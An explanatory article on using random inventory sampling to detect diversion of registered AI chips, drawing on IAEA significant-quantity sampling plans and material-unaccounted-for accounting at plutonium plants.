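# Sampling inventories of registered AI chips to detect diversion

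## Chip registries and the arithmetic of sampling

Inventory sampling is a way to check a long list of items without inspecting every one. An inspector picks entries at random, checks in person whether each item is in its listed location, and infers from the results how many of the unchecked items could be missing. Nuclear inspectors have long used this method, and researchers now propose using it for AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models.

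Proponents of chip registries would use them to enforce export controls and to police possible future treaties on AI. Tavenner (2026) recounts in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and that smugglers have repeatedly got around the restrictions. In both cases, the inspector is looking for diversion, which means that a registered chip has left its declared owner or place without a report.

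### The chip, the registry and the check

An AI chip, or accelerator, has thousands of small computing cores that work in parallel. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) explains that this design performs the most common AI operations, such as matrix multiplication, several orders of magnitude faster than an ordinary processor. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), and Nvidia is the leading designer. The chips are valuable, countable and fairly easy to carry away. A large data center holds many thousands of them, and technicians routinely replace failed ones.

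A chip registry lists individual AI chips, each with its serial number, owner and declared location. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would also record each chip's past owners, its declared use and every transfer between organizations or across borders. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would track each chip from the factory to its destruction, and thinks reports from six companies (Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by Fist and Grunewald, which would require owners to report possession, transfer and decommissioning. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares such a registry to the accounts that states keep of their nuclear material, and rates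 it feasible in the near term because so few factories make advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements and found that seven included a registry of chip locations.

No universal registry of AI chips exists. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owning company, but knowing a chip's owner does not reveal its serial number or the building it is in. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers and enforces export controls, holds license applications and export filings. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that these records show cumulative past shipments, not what a site holds today. They propose a central registry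 at BIS. For now, only one group of foreign data centers, the Data Center Validated End Users, must keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year.

Other partial records are growing. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule exempts qualifying US-headquartered users if the exporter reports the transaction. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require cloud providers outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the identity and location of GPUs. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that the software now covers more than 100,000 GPUs, or about one in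 200 of the world's advanced AI chips by Epoch AI's count. Congress may add to these records. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a report of 3 December that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee now backs a set of chip bills for the year-end defense package.

If a full registry existed, an inspector with a serial number and an address would have to establish that the chip is present, that its identity matches the entry, and that nobody has tampered with it. In the procedure Avellar and Grunewald describe, the inspector reads the serial number, examines the label for signs of interference, and probes the equipment to see that it works. Because a cheat can forge a label, they suggest a stronger check called attestation, in which the powered-on chip proves its identity with a cryptographic key that the maker embedded in it.

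Inspectors have to draw the sample from the registry and then look for each selected chip. If they pick chips off the racks and look them up in the registry, they may find unregistered chips, but they can never pick a chip that has left the building.

### Deriving the detection probability

Let S be the number of registered chips, N the number diverted and n the number inspected. The detection probability is the chance that an inspection plan finds at least one diverted chip when N have been diverted. The easiest way to calculate it is to work out the chance of finding no diverted chips and subtract that from one.

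Assume for now that looking for a diverted chip at its declared place always reveals the problem. The draw is a simple random sample, which Piepel and Brouns (1982), in *Statistical Sampling Plans for Prior Measurement Verification*, define as one where each item has an equal chance at any one selection. The first chip drawn is in its place with probability (S − N)/S. If it is, S − 1 chips remain, of which S − N − 1 are in place, so the second is also in place with probability (S − N − 1)/(S − 1). Carrying on through n draws gives the chance of a clean sample:

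(S − N)/S × (S − N − 1)/(S − 1) × … × (S − N − n + 1)/(S − n + 1)

In factorials this is (S − N)! (S − n)! / [S! (S − N − n)!], and the detection probability is one minus that. This hypergeometric formula is exact for sampling without replacement. Wendelberger's *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification* uses the same expression, with different letters, for checks on nuclear material at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

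A simpler version ignores the fact that the pool shrinks. If every draw has the same chance (S − N)/S of landing on a chip that is in place, the detection probability becomes

1 − (1 − N/S)^n

And since 1 − x is very close to e^(−x) when x is small, this in turn is close to

1 − exp(−nN/S)

Both shortcuts slightly understate the chance of detection, so they give more inspections than necessary. The last one is easy to solve for n by hand. A 90% detection probability takes about 2.3 × S/N inspections, and 95% takes about 3 × S/N.

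If 50 of 1,000 registered chips are missing, the exact formula finds the chance that a sample includes none of them by multiplying 950/1,000 by 949/999 and so on. The product is 0.105 after 43 factors and 0.099 after 44, so 44 inspections reach the 90% goal. The simpler formula gives 45 and the exponential one 47. The gap can be much wider with a small stock. For 100 items of which 3 are defective, Wendelberger calculates that a sample of 63 reaches 95%, while the simpler formula gives 99.

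The 50 in this example is the goal quantity, the number of missing chips that the plan is designed to detect. The chance of detection falls quickly if fewer chips are missing. If only 10 of the 1,000 chips were missing, the same 44 inspections would have a 36% chance of detecting at least one.

### A fixed share and a fixed number

In both shortcuts, S and N appear only as the ratio N/S, so the sample size depends on the fraction missing. For a given fraction, the size of the stock hardly matters. In Wendelberger's tables, detecting a 3% defect rate with 95% probability takes 94 checks in a population of 1,000 and 99 in a population of either 15,000 or ten million.

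The sample needed to detect missing chips stays about the same size as the registry grows only if the number of missing chips grows with it. If the goal is to detect the loss of a fixed number of chips, those chips make up a smaller fraction of a larger registry, and the sample must grow in proportion to the registry.

| Registered chips | Inspections needed if 5% are missing | Inspections needed if 50 chips are missing |
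|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 44 | 44 |
| 10,000 | 45 | 449 |
| 100,000 | 45 | 4,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 45 | 45,007 |

*Own calculation with the exact formula, for a 90% detection probability, a complete list, a simple random draw without replacement and a perfect test.*

The right-hand column matters for most of the harms that worry governments, because a smuggled cluster of a given size can train the same models whether the world has one million registered chips or fifty million. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that states do not divert declared nuclear material to weapons, also sets its goal as an absolute amount, the "significant quantity", based on the amount needed to make a bomb.

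Belfield argues that auditors need not check every chip or seller, because a data center fit for the largest training runs needs so many chips that random audits would probably catch the diversion. The argument is sound, but only if that number is large relative to the whole registered stock, which keeps growing. If software advances also let developers do dangerous work with fewer chips, the goal quantity will fall. A larger registry and a smaller goal quantity both increase the required sample size.

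### What "90% confidence" means

People often describe a plan like the one above as giving "90% confidence". In Wendelberger's customary wording, a clean sample allows a statement, at a 95% confidence level, that at least 97% of the population is good. Statisticians take the confidence level to mean that the procedure would raise an alarm 90% (or 95%) of the time if the goal quantity were missing. The 90% figure is easily misread as the probability that nothing is missing after a clean inspection. That probability is a degree of belief, and calculating it requires first saying how likely diversion seemed before the inspection.

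Bayes' rule makes the difference concrete. Suppose an intelligence tip has left an inspector 80% sure that an owner diverted 50 of its 1,000 chips, and suppose the only alternative is that it diverted none. The inspector checks 44 chips and finds all of them. A clean sample had a probability of 0.099 if the chips were gone and of 1 if they were not, so the probability of diversion is now

(0.80 × 0.099) / (0.80 × 0.099 + 0.20 × 1) ≈ 0.28

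Although the plan had a 90% detection probability and the result was clean, the inspector should still assign a 28% probability to 50 chips being missing. If the inspector had initially put that probability at only 10%, the same clean result would have lowered it to about 1%.

There are decent reasons to write inspection plans in terms of detection probability. The parties to a treaty will not agree on how honest each of them is, and they don't need to agree on that to use detection probability. A would-be diverter also cares about the probability of detection when deciding whether to take the risk.

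### Where the formulas can fail

These calculations assume that the registry is complete, because a sample from it is evidence only about the chips it lists. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that the IAEA's older system of nuclear verification, which concentrated on the facilities that states had declared, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Better sampling calculations at the declared sites would not have revealed them.

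The formulas also assume that the draw is random and that the owner cannot predict it. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, makes the second point about a bill that passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026. The bill would accept "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one of the security mechanisms for exported chips. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" does not require random or short-notice visits, and that an owner with warning can rearrange things before the auditors arrive. An owner who knows which serial numbers will be checked needs to have only those chips in place.

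Inspectors may also avoid random draws to save money, since it is cheaper to check many chips in one building than one chip in each of many buildings. Piepel and Brouns note that such cluster sampling saves time but often needs a larger sample for the same detection capability. Suppose the 1,000 chips are spread evenly over 20 sites and a diverter takes all 50 from one site. An inspector who picks one site at random and checks all 50 chips registered there has only a 5% chance of detecting the diversion, despite making more checks than the 44 in the example. Getting to 90% this way requires checking 900 chips at 18 sites. Checking one chip at each of the 20 sites would certainly catch this diverter, but it would do much worse against one who took two or three chips from every site.

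The required sample size also depends on test sensitivity, the chance that inspecting the declared location of a diverted or substituted chip reveals the problem. The calculations so far have assumed a sensitivity of 100%, but it may be far lower if a convincing dummy is in the rack. If the sensitivity is q and checks are independent, the simpler formula becomes 1 − (1 − qN/S)^n. At q = 0.5, the example needs 91 inspections instead of 45. If the dummies fool every check the inspector knows how to make, q is zero and even a full count would not reveal the problem.

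The last assumption, that a mismatch always means diversion, fails because real records contain mistakes. Piepel and Brouns stress that even a complete census suffers from measurement, transcription and other human errors. Ordinary maintenance could also produce many false alarms, which are discrepancies that raise suspicion although nothing was diverted. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at a US supercomputing center, where technicians replaced about 0.45% a year. If an honest owner of 1,000 chips forgets to register a year of such swaps, a sample of 44 has about an 18% chance of including at least one stale entry. For an honest owner of 10,000 chips, where a goal quantity of 50 calls for 449 inspections, the chance is about 87% (own calculations, assuming a perfect test and no other errors). That owner would have some 45 stale entries, nearly as many as the 50 missing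 chips that the plan is meant to find. An inspector facing records like these has to trace each mismatch through repair logs and shipping papers before calling it diversion.

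## Nuclear inspectors' sampling for one significant quantity

The IAEA had to decide how much missing material its inspections should be able to detect, how soon, and with what probability. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons accept IAEA inspections of their peaceful nuclear activities. Cochran (2005) recounts in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* how the numbers were set. The standard inspection agreement calls for "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", but does not define "timely" or "significant". In 1977, after several years of work, a group of technical advisers proposed values for the significant quantity (SQ), the detection time, the detection probability and the false alarm probability. They offered these values as provisional guidelines for planning inspections,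 and the IAEA accepted them as such.

### The amount and the deadline

In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) defines a significant quantity (SQ) as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". The figure allows for unavoidable losses in processing. The IAEA warns against confusing it with a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

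The SQ for plutonium is 8 kg. For uranium it depends on enrichment, the share of the isotope uranium-235 (about 0.7% in natural uranium). The SQ is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, where the share is 20% or more, and 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, which a bomb-maker would have to enrich further.

The IAEA also estimates each material's conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn it into the metal parts of a bomb. The 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary lists the matching detection deadlines, called timeliness goals.

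| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unirradiated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | One month |
| Unirradiated highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 8 kg, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 months | Three months |
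| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The deadlines are meant to let inspectors discover a diversion in roughly the time it takes to make the bomb parts. Estimates of this conversion time assume that the state has already built every plant it needs, tested the process and prepared the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. If the IAEA has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, it may set longer deadlines.

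At each facility, inspectors must therefore be able to conclude both that nobody diverted an SQ over the whole accounting period and that nobody removed one abruptly between visits. Heinonen (2017) reports that the accounting period is usually a year, and that in practice the IAEA gives the first of these goals more weight when it evaluates its own performance.

The IAEA commonly plans for a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%, and uses a high value where inspectors would find it hard to check again later. For example, spent reactor fuel becomes hard to reach once the operator has loaded it into dry storage casks, so the IAEA requires a high probability for the check before loading, according to *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds* (Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues, 2019). Repeated inspections raise the overall probability of detection. Five independent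 inspections at 20% each have a 67% chance of catching a diversion that persists through all of them (own calculation).

### From kilograms to a number of items

To plan an inspection, the IAEA first sorts the inventory into strata. A stratum is a group of items that are physically and chemically similar and that the operator accounts for using the same method. Fresh fuel could form one stratum and spent fuel another.

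The planner then divides the goal amount, here one SQ, by the average amount of material in an item and rounds up. The result, d, is the smallest number of items that a diverter would have to empty. The last input is β, the accepted chance of missing the diversion, which is 0.1 for a 90% detection probability. The number of items to inspect is

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

rounded up to a whole number. N here is the number of all items in the stratum, whereas in the opening section N was the number of diverted chips and S the whole stock.

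If inspectors check n of the N items at random, each diverted item escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N. If the d diverted items are treated as independent, they all escape with probability (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

The simpler formula in the opening section treats the inspector's draws as independent. The IAEA's approximation is much more accurate when only a few items are missing. For the earlier example of 3 defective items among 100, it gives a sample size of 64, one more than the exact answer.

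The IAEA formula is also accurate in other cases. Krieger and Burr compared it with an exact calculation in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing*. In every case relevant to nuclear inspections, the formula gave either the exact sample size or up to three more samples than necessary, so the sample was never too small. Wendelberger warns that the approximations used in US audits of nuclear material can give samples that are too large or too small. Those audits start from a percentage of defective items, which may not correspond to a whole number of items.

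Krieger and colleagues give an example that shows the procedure at work. A storage pond holds 2,500 spent fuel assemblies from a boiling-water reactor, with an average of 2 kg of plutonium in each. A diverter who wants 8 kg has to empty four of them, so d = 4. For a 90% detection probability, the calculation is

n = 2,500 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)) = 2,500 × 0.4377 ≈ 1,095

Inspectors would have to check 44% of the pond, because four assemblies are easy to miss among 2,500. They have to check a larger share if a single item contains a full significant quantity. In another example, 500 assemblies from a pressurized-water reactor hold 9 kg of plutonium each, so a diverter needs only one, and inspectors have to check 450.

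### Gross, partial and bias defects

Each of the 2,500 assemblies in the pond contains 96 fuel pins, so a diverter could get the same 8 kg by removing a few pins from many assemblies instead of taking whole ones. The IAEA therefore distinguishes three levels of defect. An item has a gross defect if all or most of its declared material is missing, a partial defect if some fraction remains, and a bias defect if only a small fraction is missing.

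Smaller defects require better instruments. Krieger and colleagues considered three:

- The Improved Cerenkov Viewing Device shows an inspector the glow that irradiated fuel gives off under water. They assume that it exposes a falsified assembly only if every pin is missing. An experienced inspector needs about three seconds per assembly.
- The Digital Cerenkov Viewing Device adds a camera and image analysis. They assume that it detects the removal of 30% or more of the pins, and it takes about a minute.
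- Passive Gamma Emission Tomography measures the gamma radiation from an assembly that the operator has lifted into a ring of detectors. It can detect a single missing pin, but takes about seven minutes including the placement.

A diverter who removes fewer pins per assembly has to tamper with more assemblies, and this determines how many checks inspectors must make with each instrument. A diverter can stay just below the 30% threshold by taking 28 pins from each assembly, but then needs 14 assemblies to collect 8 kg. Finding at least one of those 14 takes 380 checks, all by tomography. If the diverter takes 95 of the 96 pins, five assemblies are enough. Finding one of them takes 923 checks, and inspectors can use the digital viewer for the 543 beyond the original 380. A diverter who takes every pin needs only four assemblies. Finding one of them takes 1,095 checks, and inspectors can use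 the simple viewer for the additional 172.

These measurements would take an experienced inspector about 53 hours, which Krieger and colleagues call unrealistic. Lowering the detection probability to 50% would cut the work to 398 checks and about 17 hours.

More checks with the simple viewer cannot make up for a shortage of precise checks by tomography. Krieger and colleagues calculated that, for a pond of 2,000 assemblies with 4 kg of plutonium each, the detection probability falls to about 3% if inspectors examine 1,980 with the viewer and only the other 20 by tomography. This is because a diverter can evade the viewer by leaving one pin in each falsified assembly.

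The IAEA accounts for this by separating the selection probability, which is the chance that the sample includes a defective item, from the identification probability, which is the test sensitivity described in the opening section. The IAEA's planning software, which Bevill, Binner and Norman describe in *SAMPLAN*, searches for the least costly mix of many quick measurements and a few precise laboratory samples that reaches the required overall probability.

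Krieger and colleagues did not model a diverter who replaces the stolen pins with dummies that give off a similar signal.

### Unequal items and simulated diversions

The sample-size formula assumes that every item in a stratum holds the same amount of material, but real items vary. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* (Norman, Krieger and Burr, 2017) models a diverter who collects an SQ by emptying as few items as possible. The number of emptied items then depends on the masses in the stratum, and so does the sample size needed to find one of them.

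In the pond of 2,500 assemblies, the average of 2 kg implies that a diverter would have to empty four assemblies, but three would be enough if the diverter could find ones that each held at least 2.7 kg. The 1,095 planned checks would then have an 82% chance of finding at least one emptied assembly, instead of 90%. Getting back to 90% would take 1,340 checks (own calculations with the IAEA formula).

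Mixing two kinds of item in one pond causes a similar shortfall. Krieger and colleagues considered 217 assemblies with 1.5 kg of plutonium each and 297 with 3 kg. They planned sampling for each group separately to give a 90% chance of detection, then supposed that the diverter took 2 kg from the first group and 6 kg from the second. The combined detection probability was 88%. Fourteen extra checks restored it to 90% for every whole-kilogram split between the groups, although one split in half kilograms still gave 89.8%. Errors of this size are tolerable, and planners can fix them with little extra work once they know about them.

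Taking unequal amounts does not always help the diverter. Krieger and colleagues tested a sampling plan designed for a 50% probability of detection in a pond of 2,000 assemblies, with a diverter who took 4 pins from each of 21 assemblies and 30 pins from each of 10. The probability of detection was 85% or 91%, depending on the order in which inspectors used their instruments. Taking pins from 31 assemblies gave the inspectors more chances to detect the diversion. Krieger and colleagues left open whether a plan designed for equal removals works against every unequal scheme.

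*Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* (2021) simulated diversions of zero to two SQs, using typical inspection data, and estimated how often inspectors would notice. The simulation agreed with the IAEA's standard models when it used the same assumptions. Without the assumption of equal defects, partial-defect measurements behaved in complicated ways. The paper also reports measurements of research-reactor fuel, taken while its plates were removed one by one, and fits curves to the instrument's response. It compares these curves with the usual model, which assumes that measurement errors follow a bell curve, and suggests that insights from the comparison could make inspections more effective. For someone designing an inspection plan, uncertainty about what the instrument will detect looks like a bigger problem than the small error in the sampling formula.

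### The dispute over the significant quantity

All these sample sizes depend on the SQ, which critics have long argued is too large. In 1994 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, called for an eightfold cut in the SQs for plutonium and highly enriched uranium. A later NRDC report described the IAEA's figures as "outdated, technically erroneous, and even dangerous".

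Cochran repeats the demand and gives the group's estimates of what a weapon requires. For a 20-kiloton explosion, roughly the yield of the Nagasaki bomb, a state with little technical skill would need about 6 kg of plutonium or 16 kg of highly enriched uranium. A highly skilled state would need about 3 kg of plutonium or 5 kg of uranium. For a one-kiloton weapon, the highly skilled state would need only 1 kg of plutonium or 2.5 kg of uranium, close to what the SQs would be after an eightfold cut. The IAEA's figures also allow for processing losses, so the comparison slightly overstates the gap. Still, the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's value.

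Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, argues that people on all sides misunderstand the significant quantity (SQ). They often take it to be the amount in one bomb or the minimum needed to build one, and Moore considers both descriptions incorrect. The SQ is a planning value that helps determine what kind of inspections a facility gets and how often. Moore accepts that there is arguably a gap in the system if a state can build a weapon from less than one SQ, and wants the risk kept under review. But halving the SQ for plutonium would require inspections about twice as often, and the IAEA is chronically short of money, so any change becomes a political fight among its member states.

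For the pond of 2,500 assemblies, lowering the SQ from 8 kg to 4 kg would increase the 90% plan from 1,095 checks to 1,710, and the measuring time from 53 hours to about 93. An SQ of 1 kg would require 2,250 checks and about 209 hours, since most of the checks would involve tomography. A plan designed for 8 kg would still have about a 68% chance of detecting the diversion of 4 kg (own calculations, with the instruments and times that Krieger and colleagues assume).

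The critics have a good case that a capable state needs less than 8 kg of plutonium, but that does not mean every SQ is too large. Arms Control Wonk (2012) put the critical mass of uranium inside a beryllium reflector at about 28 kg at 90% enrichment and about 400 kg at 20%. The SQ counts only the uranium-235, so it amounts to 28 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment and 125 kg at 20%. Relative to the critical mass, the threshold is therefore much stricter for uranium at the bottom of the "highly enriched" range.

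The deadlines have drawn criticism too. Cochran estimates that in 1945 Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less, which supports the IAEA's conversion time of 7–10 days for metal. He finds it puzzling that the timeliness goal for the same material is a month. Even a month would leave too little time for diplomatic pressure to stop a state from finishing its weapon. Cochran adds that limited resources and resistance from member states keep inspections less frequent than the goals imply. According to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, the detection goals have stayed the same, but the IAEA no longer applies them everywhere.

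### What carries over to chips

AI chips are more like the fuel assemblies in these examples than like plutonium powder or solution. They are whole items that an inspector can count, and each has its own identity. For areas that contain only such items, the IAEA expects the books and the physical count to match exactly. Any difference points to a problem, such as an accounting mistake, that inspectors should investigate. This standard is much easier to apply than the one for plants that handle plutonium in bulk, where some material unaccounted for is normal.

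Unique chip identities also help against what the IAEA calls borrowing, in which a state fills the gaps at one facility with material from another while inspectors are there. The IAEA counters this by inspecting several facilities at once, or at random times and on short notice. A borrowed chip would have the wrong serial number, so the operator would also have to forge its identity.

The three levels of defect also apply if inspectors sample servers instead of single chips. Suppose a site has 10,000 servers with eight chips each, and a diverter wants 800 chips. Taking all the chips from 100 servers creates gross defects, and inspectors need 228 quick checks for a 90% chance of finding one. Taking one chip from each of 800 servers creates partial defects. Inspectors then need only 29 checks for the same chance, but they have to account for all eight chips in every server they select (own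 calculations with the IAEA formula). A plan that covers both cases would combine a few thorough checks with many quick ones, as in the fuel pond.

The formula works unchanged for chips, and it requires fewer checks if the goal is to detect the loss of a large number of them. A fuel pond needs so many inspections because four or five assemblies can contain a whole SQ. To have a 90% chance of detecting that 1,000 chips are missing from a stock of a million, inspectors would need to check about 2,300, or 0.23% of the stock.

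A chip equivalent of the SQ would need a different basis from the nuclear one. People disagree about the SQ because they make different assumptions about weapon design, processing losses and the skill of the state, but the physics of a chain reaction limits how far apart their answers can be. No physical constant fixes how many chips are dangerous, and the number changes with chip speed, software efficiency and how long the developer is willing to run the chips. The timeliness goal would also need a new basis, because a stolen chip needs no conversion and can be used as soon as it is installed. A deadline for chips would have to come from the time a developer needs to do something dangerous with them, such as the length of a training run.

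## Material unaccounted for in plants that handle plutonium in bulk

Some nuclear plants handle plutonium as a solution or powder, so inspectors cannot count it as they count the assemblies in a fuel pond. A reprocessing plant chops up spent fuel, dissolves it in nitric acid and separates out the plutonium. A mixed-oxide (MOX) plant blends plutonium powder with uranium powder to make new fuel. Operators of these plants have to measure their plutonium by weighing, sampling and analyzing it, and every measurement has some error. The measured amount therefore differs from the recorded amount even when nobody has taken anything. Accounts for chips would show a similar gap if their records were poor.

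### The balance equation

The operator closes the books at intervals, normally once a year, and takes stock of what is physically there. Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the amount the books imply minus the amount measured:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg, including measured waste, it should have 600 kg left. If the operator finds only 590 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 10 kg. A positive MUF is an apparent loss, and a negative MUF is an apparent gain.

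Hansard (1994), the record of the British Parliament, gives ten years of plutonium figures for the Sellafield nuclear site, up to 1991–92. They range from an apparent loss of 11.5 kg in 1990–91 to an apparent gain of 9.8 kg the following year. Sellafield appeared to gain plutonium in six of the ten years and lose it in the other four. An error in the stocktake between 1990–91 and 1991–92 would produce a large loss followed by a large gain, because that stocktake gives both the closing stock for the first year and the opening stock for the second, which enter the equation with opposite signs.

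Measurement error is only one cause of material unaccounted for (MUF). Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, also list scrap and waste that are hard to measure, operator incompetence, theft and diversion. They say MUF often comes from holdup, powder that sticks to equipment and collects in its cracks, corners and pores. Holdup can grow for years, and the operator may have to dismantle the equipment to measure it properly.

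### Random and systematic error

The operator can estimate the typical size of the error in MUF from the precision of the instruments. If the errors in the four terms are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up, even for the terms that the equation subtracts:

σ²(MUF) = σ²(opening stock) + σ²(receipts) + σ²(shipments) + σ²(closing stock)

Each term's standard deviation is its relative error multiplied by the amount of material. In a plant that processes far more plutonium in a year than it holds at the stocktake, most of the uncertainty comes from receipts and shipments, so the uncertainty grows with throughput.

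Random errors vary from one measurement to the next and partly cancel out. Systematic errors, such as those from a badly calibrated scale, push every result in the same direction. If a plant measures 8,000 kg of plutonium a year in 400 batches of 20 kg, a random error of 0.5%, or 0.1 kg per batch, adds up to only 2 kg over the year, because the total grows with the square root of the number of batches. A systematic error of the same size adds up to 40 kg. Measuring the same plutonium in 1,600 smaller batches would cut the random error to 1 kg but leave the systematic error at 40 kg (own calculations). Part of a systematic error cancels if the same instrument measures what enters and what leaves.

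A small reprocessing plant at Karlsruhe, Germany, had a systematic error of this kind. Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, report that the operator filtered its samples before analyzing them, so the analysis missed any plutonium in undissolved fuel particles. The amounts were very small, but taking more samples in the same way would not have revealed them.

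### From a false-alarm rate to a detectable loss

If nothing is missing and the errors follow a bell curve, MUF varies around zero with standard deviation σ and exceeds 1.645σ in 5% of accounting periods. Inspectors who accept a 5% false-alarm rate can therefore set the alarm threshold at 1.645σ.

If an amount L is missing, MUF varies around L instead, and the probability of an alarm is

Φ(L/σ − 1.645)

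where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations from its mean. A loss exactly equal to the threshold has a 50% chance of raising the alarm. For a 95% chance, the loss has to be another 1.645σ larger:

L = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

The IAEA once used the same multiplier to calculate the smallest loss it could expect accounting to detect, according to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*.

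The Rokkasho plant in Japan is designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. The fuel is about 1% plutonium, so some 8,000 kg of plutonium passes through the plant each year. A measurement uncertainty of 1% is then 80 kg, or ten SQs of 8 kg each. Shirley Johnson, who used to lead the IAEA's safeguards project at Rokkasho, gives this calculation in *The Safeguards at Reprocessing Plants under a Fissile Material (Cutoff) Treaty* (2009), in a passage that Kuperman and colleagues quote.

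If the 80 kg is one standard deviation, the alarm threshold is 132 kg and the loss detectable with 95% probability is 263 kg, or about 33 SQs. Marvin Miller of MIT made a similar estimate in 1990 and got 246 kg.

| Plutonium missing over the year | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 8 kg (one SQ) | 6% |
| 40 kg | 13% |
| 80 kg | 26% |
| 132 kg | 50% |
| 160 kg | 64% |
| 263 kg | 95% |

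*Own calculation for one balance a year, with a standard deviation of 80 kg and bell-curve errors.*

Taking enough plutonium for a bomb barely changes the chance of an alarm, so a shortfall below the alarm threshold is weak evidence for or against diversion. In February 2005, when Sellafield's accounts showed nearly 30 kg of plutonium missing, the UK Atomic Energy Authority said that the amount was within international standards and that there was no evidence of a real loss, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Plant Can't Account for 66 Pounds of Plutonium*.

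*Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* argues that inspectors should tolerate more false alarms, as airport security has done since the attacks of September 2001. A somewhat lower threshold may be worthwhile, but it would not be enough at the 800-tonne plant. A 95% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg there would require a threshold so low that an honest operator would set off the alarm in 94% of years. To keep false alarms at 5% as well, the standard deviation of material unaccounted for would have to be about 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of throughput (own calculations). Kuperman and colleagues add that operators who face frequent false alarms may start ignoring them or switch off the detection system.

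The result depends heavily on the 1% figure. The IAEA still listed it in 2022 as the expected uncertainty for plutonium reprocessing, along with 0.5% for plutonium fuel fabrication. The IAEA set these values in the 1970s as a standard that plants could achieve in normal operation, so the unchanged number is weak evidence for critics' claim that measurement has not improved. James Lovett, a former IAEA official, wrote in Physics and Society (1990) that experts thought 0.2% to 0.4% attainable, and he took 0.3% as a reasonable guess. At 0.3%, the plant could still lose about 75 kg in a year, or more than nine SQs, before the chance of an alarm reached 95%.

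### Discrepancies in Japan, France and Britain

At the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility, a MOX plant at Tokai in Japan, operators noticed soon after start-up in 1988 that plutonium was sticking inside the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets where they process the powder. The plant's owner and Los Alamos National Laboratory built a system to measure this holdup without opening the gloveboxes, with an uncertainty of about 15%. By 1994 MUF had reached about 69 kg, so an uncertainty of 15% amounted to about 10 kg. Even if all the missing plutonium was in the gloveboxes, the IAEA could not rule out at 95% confidence that someone had diverted an SQ.

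The IAEA wanted the owner to cut the gloveboxes open and measure the plutonium directly. The owner refused, and the dispute continued until the Nuclear Control Institute, an American advocacy group, made it public in 1994. The owner then shut down the plant and spent $100 million to remove and replace gloveboxes. In November 1996 it announced that MUF was below 10 kg, which could still be more than one SQ. The announcement came over two years after the public disclosure, although the IAEA aimed to detect a diversion of such material within a month.

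A reprocessing plant at Tokai had a larger gap. In January 2003 Japan disclosed that the plant had recovered 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than the estimated amount in the fuel it received. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the plant had recovered 6,890 kg, so the gap was nearly 3% of the total. Japan later attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the fuel's metal cladding and 29 kg to radioactive decay, which left 59 kg unexplained. Kuperman and colleagues doubt that anyone could know these amounts so precisely, because plutonium in waste is hard to measure.

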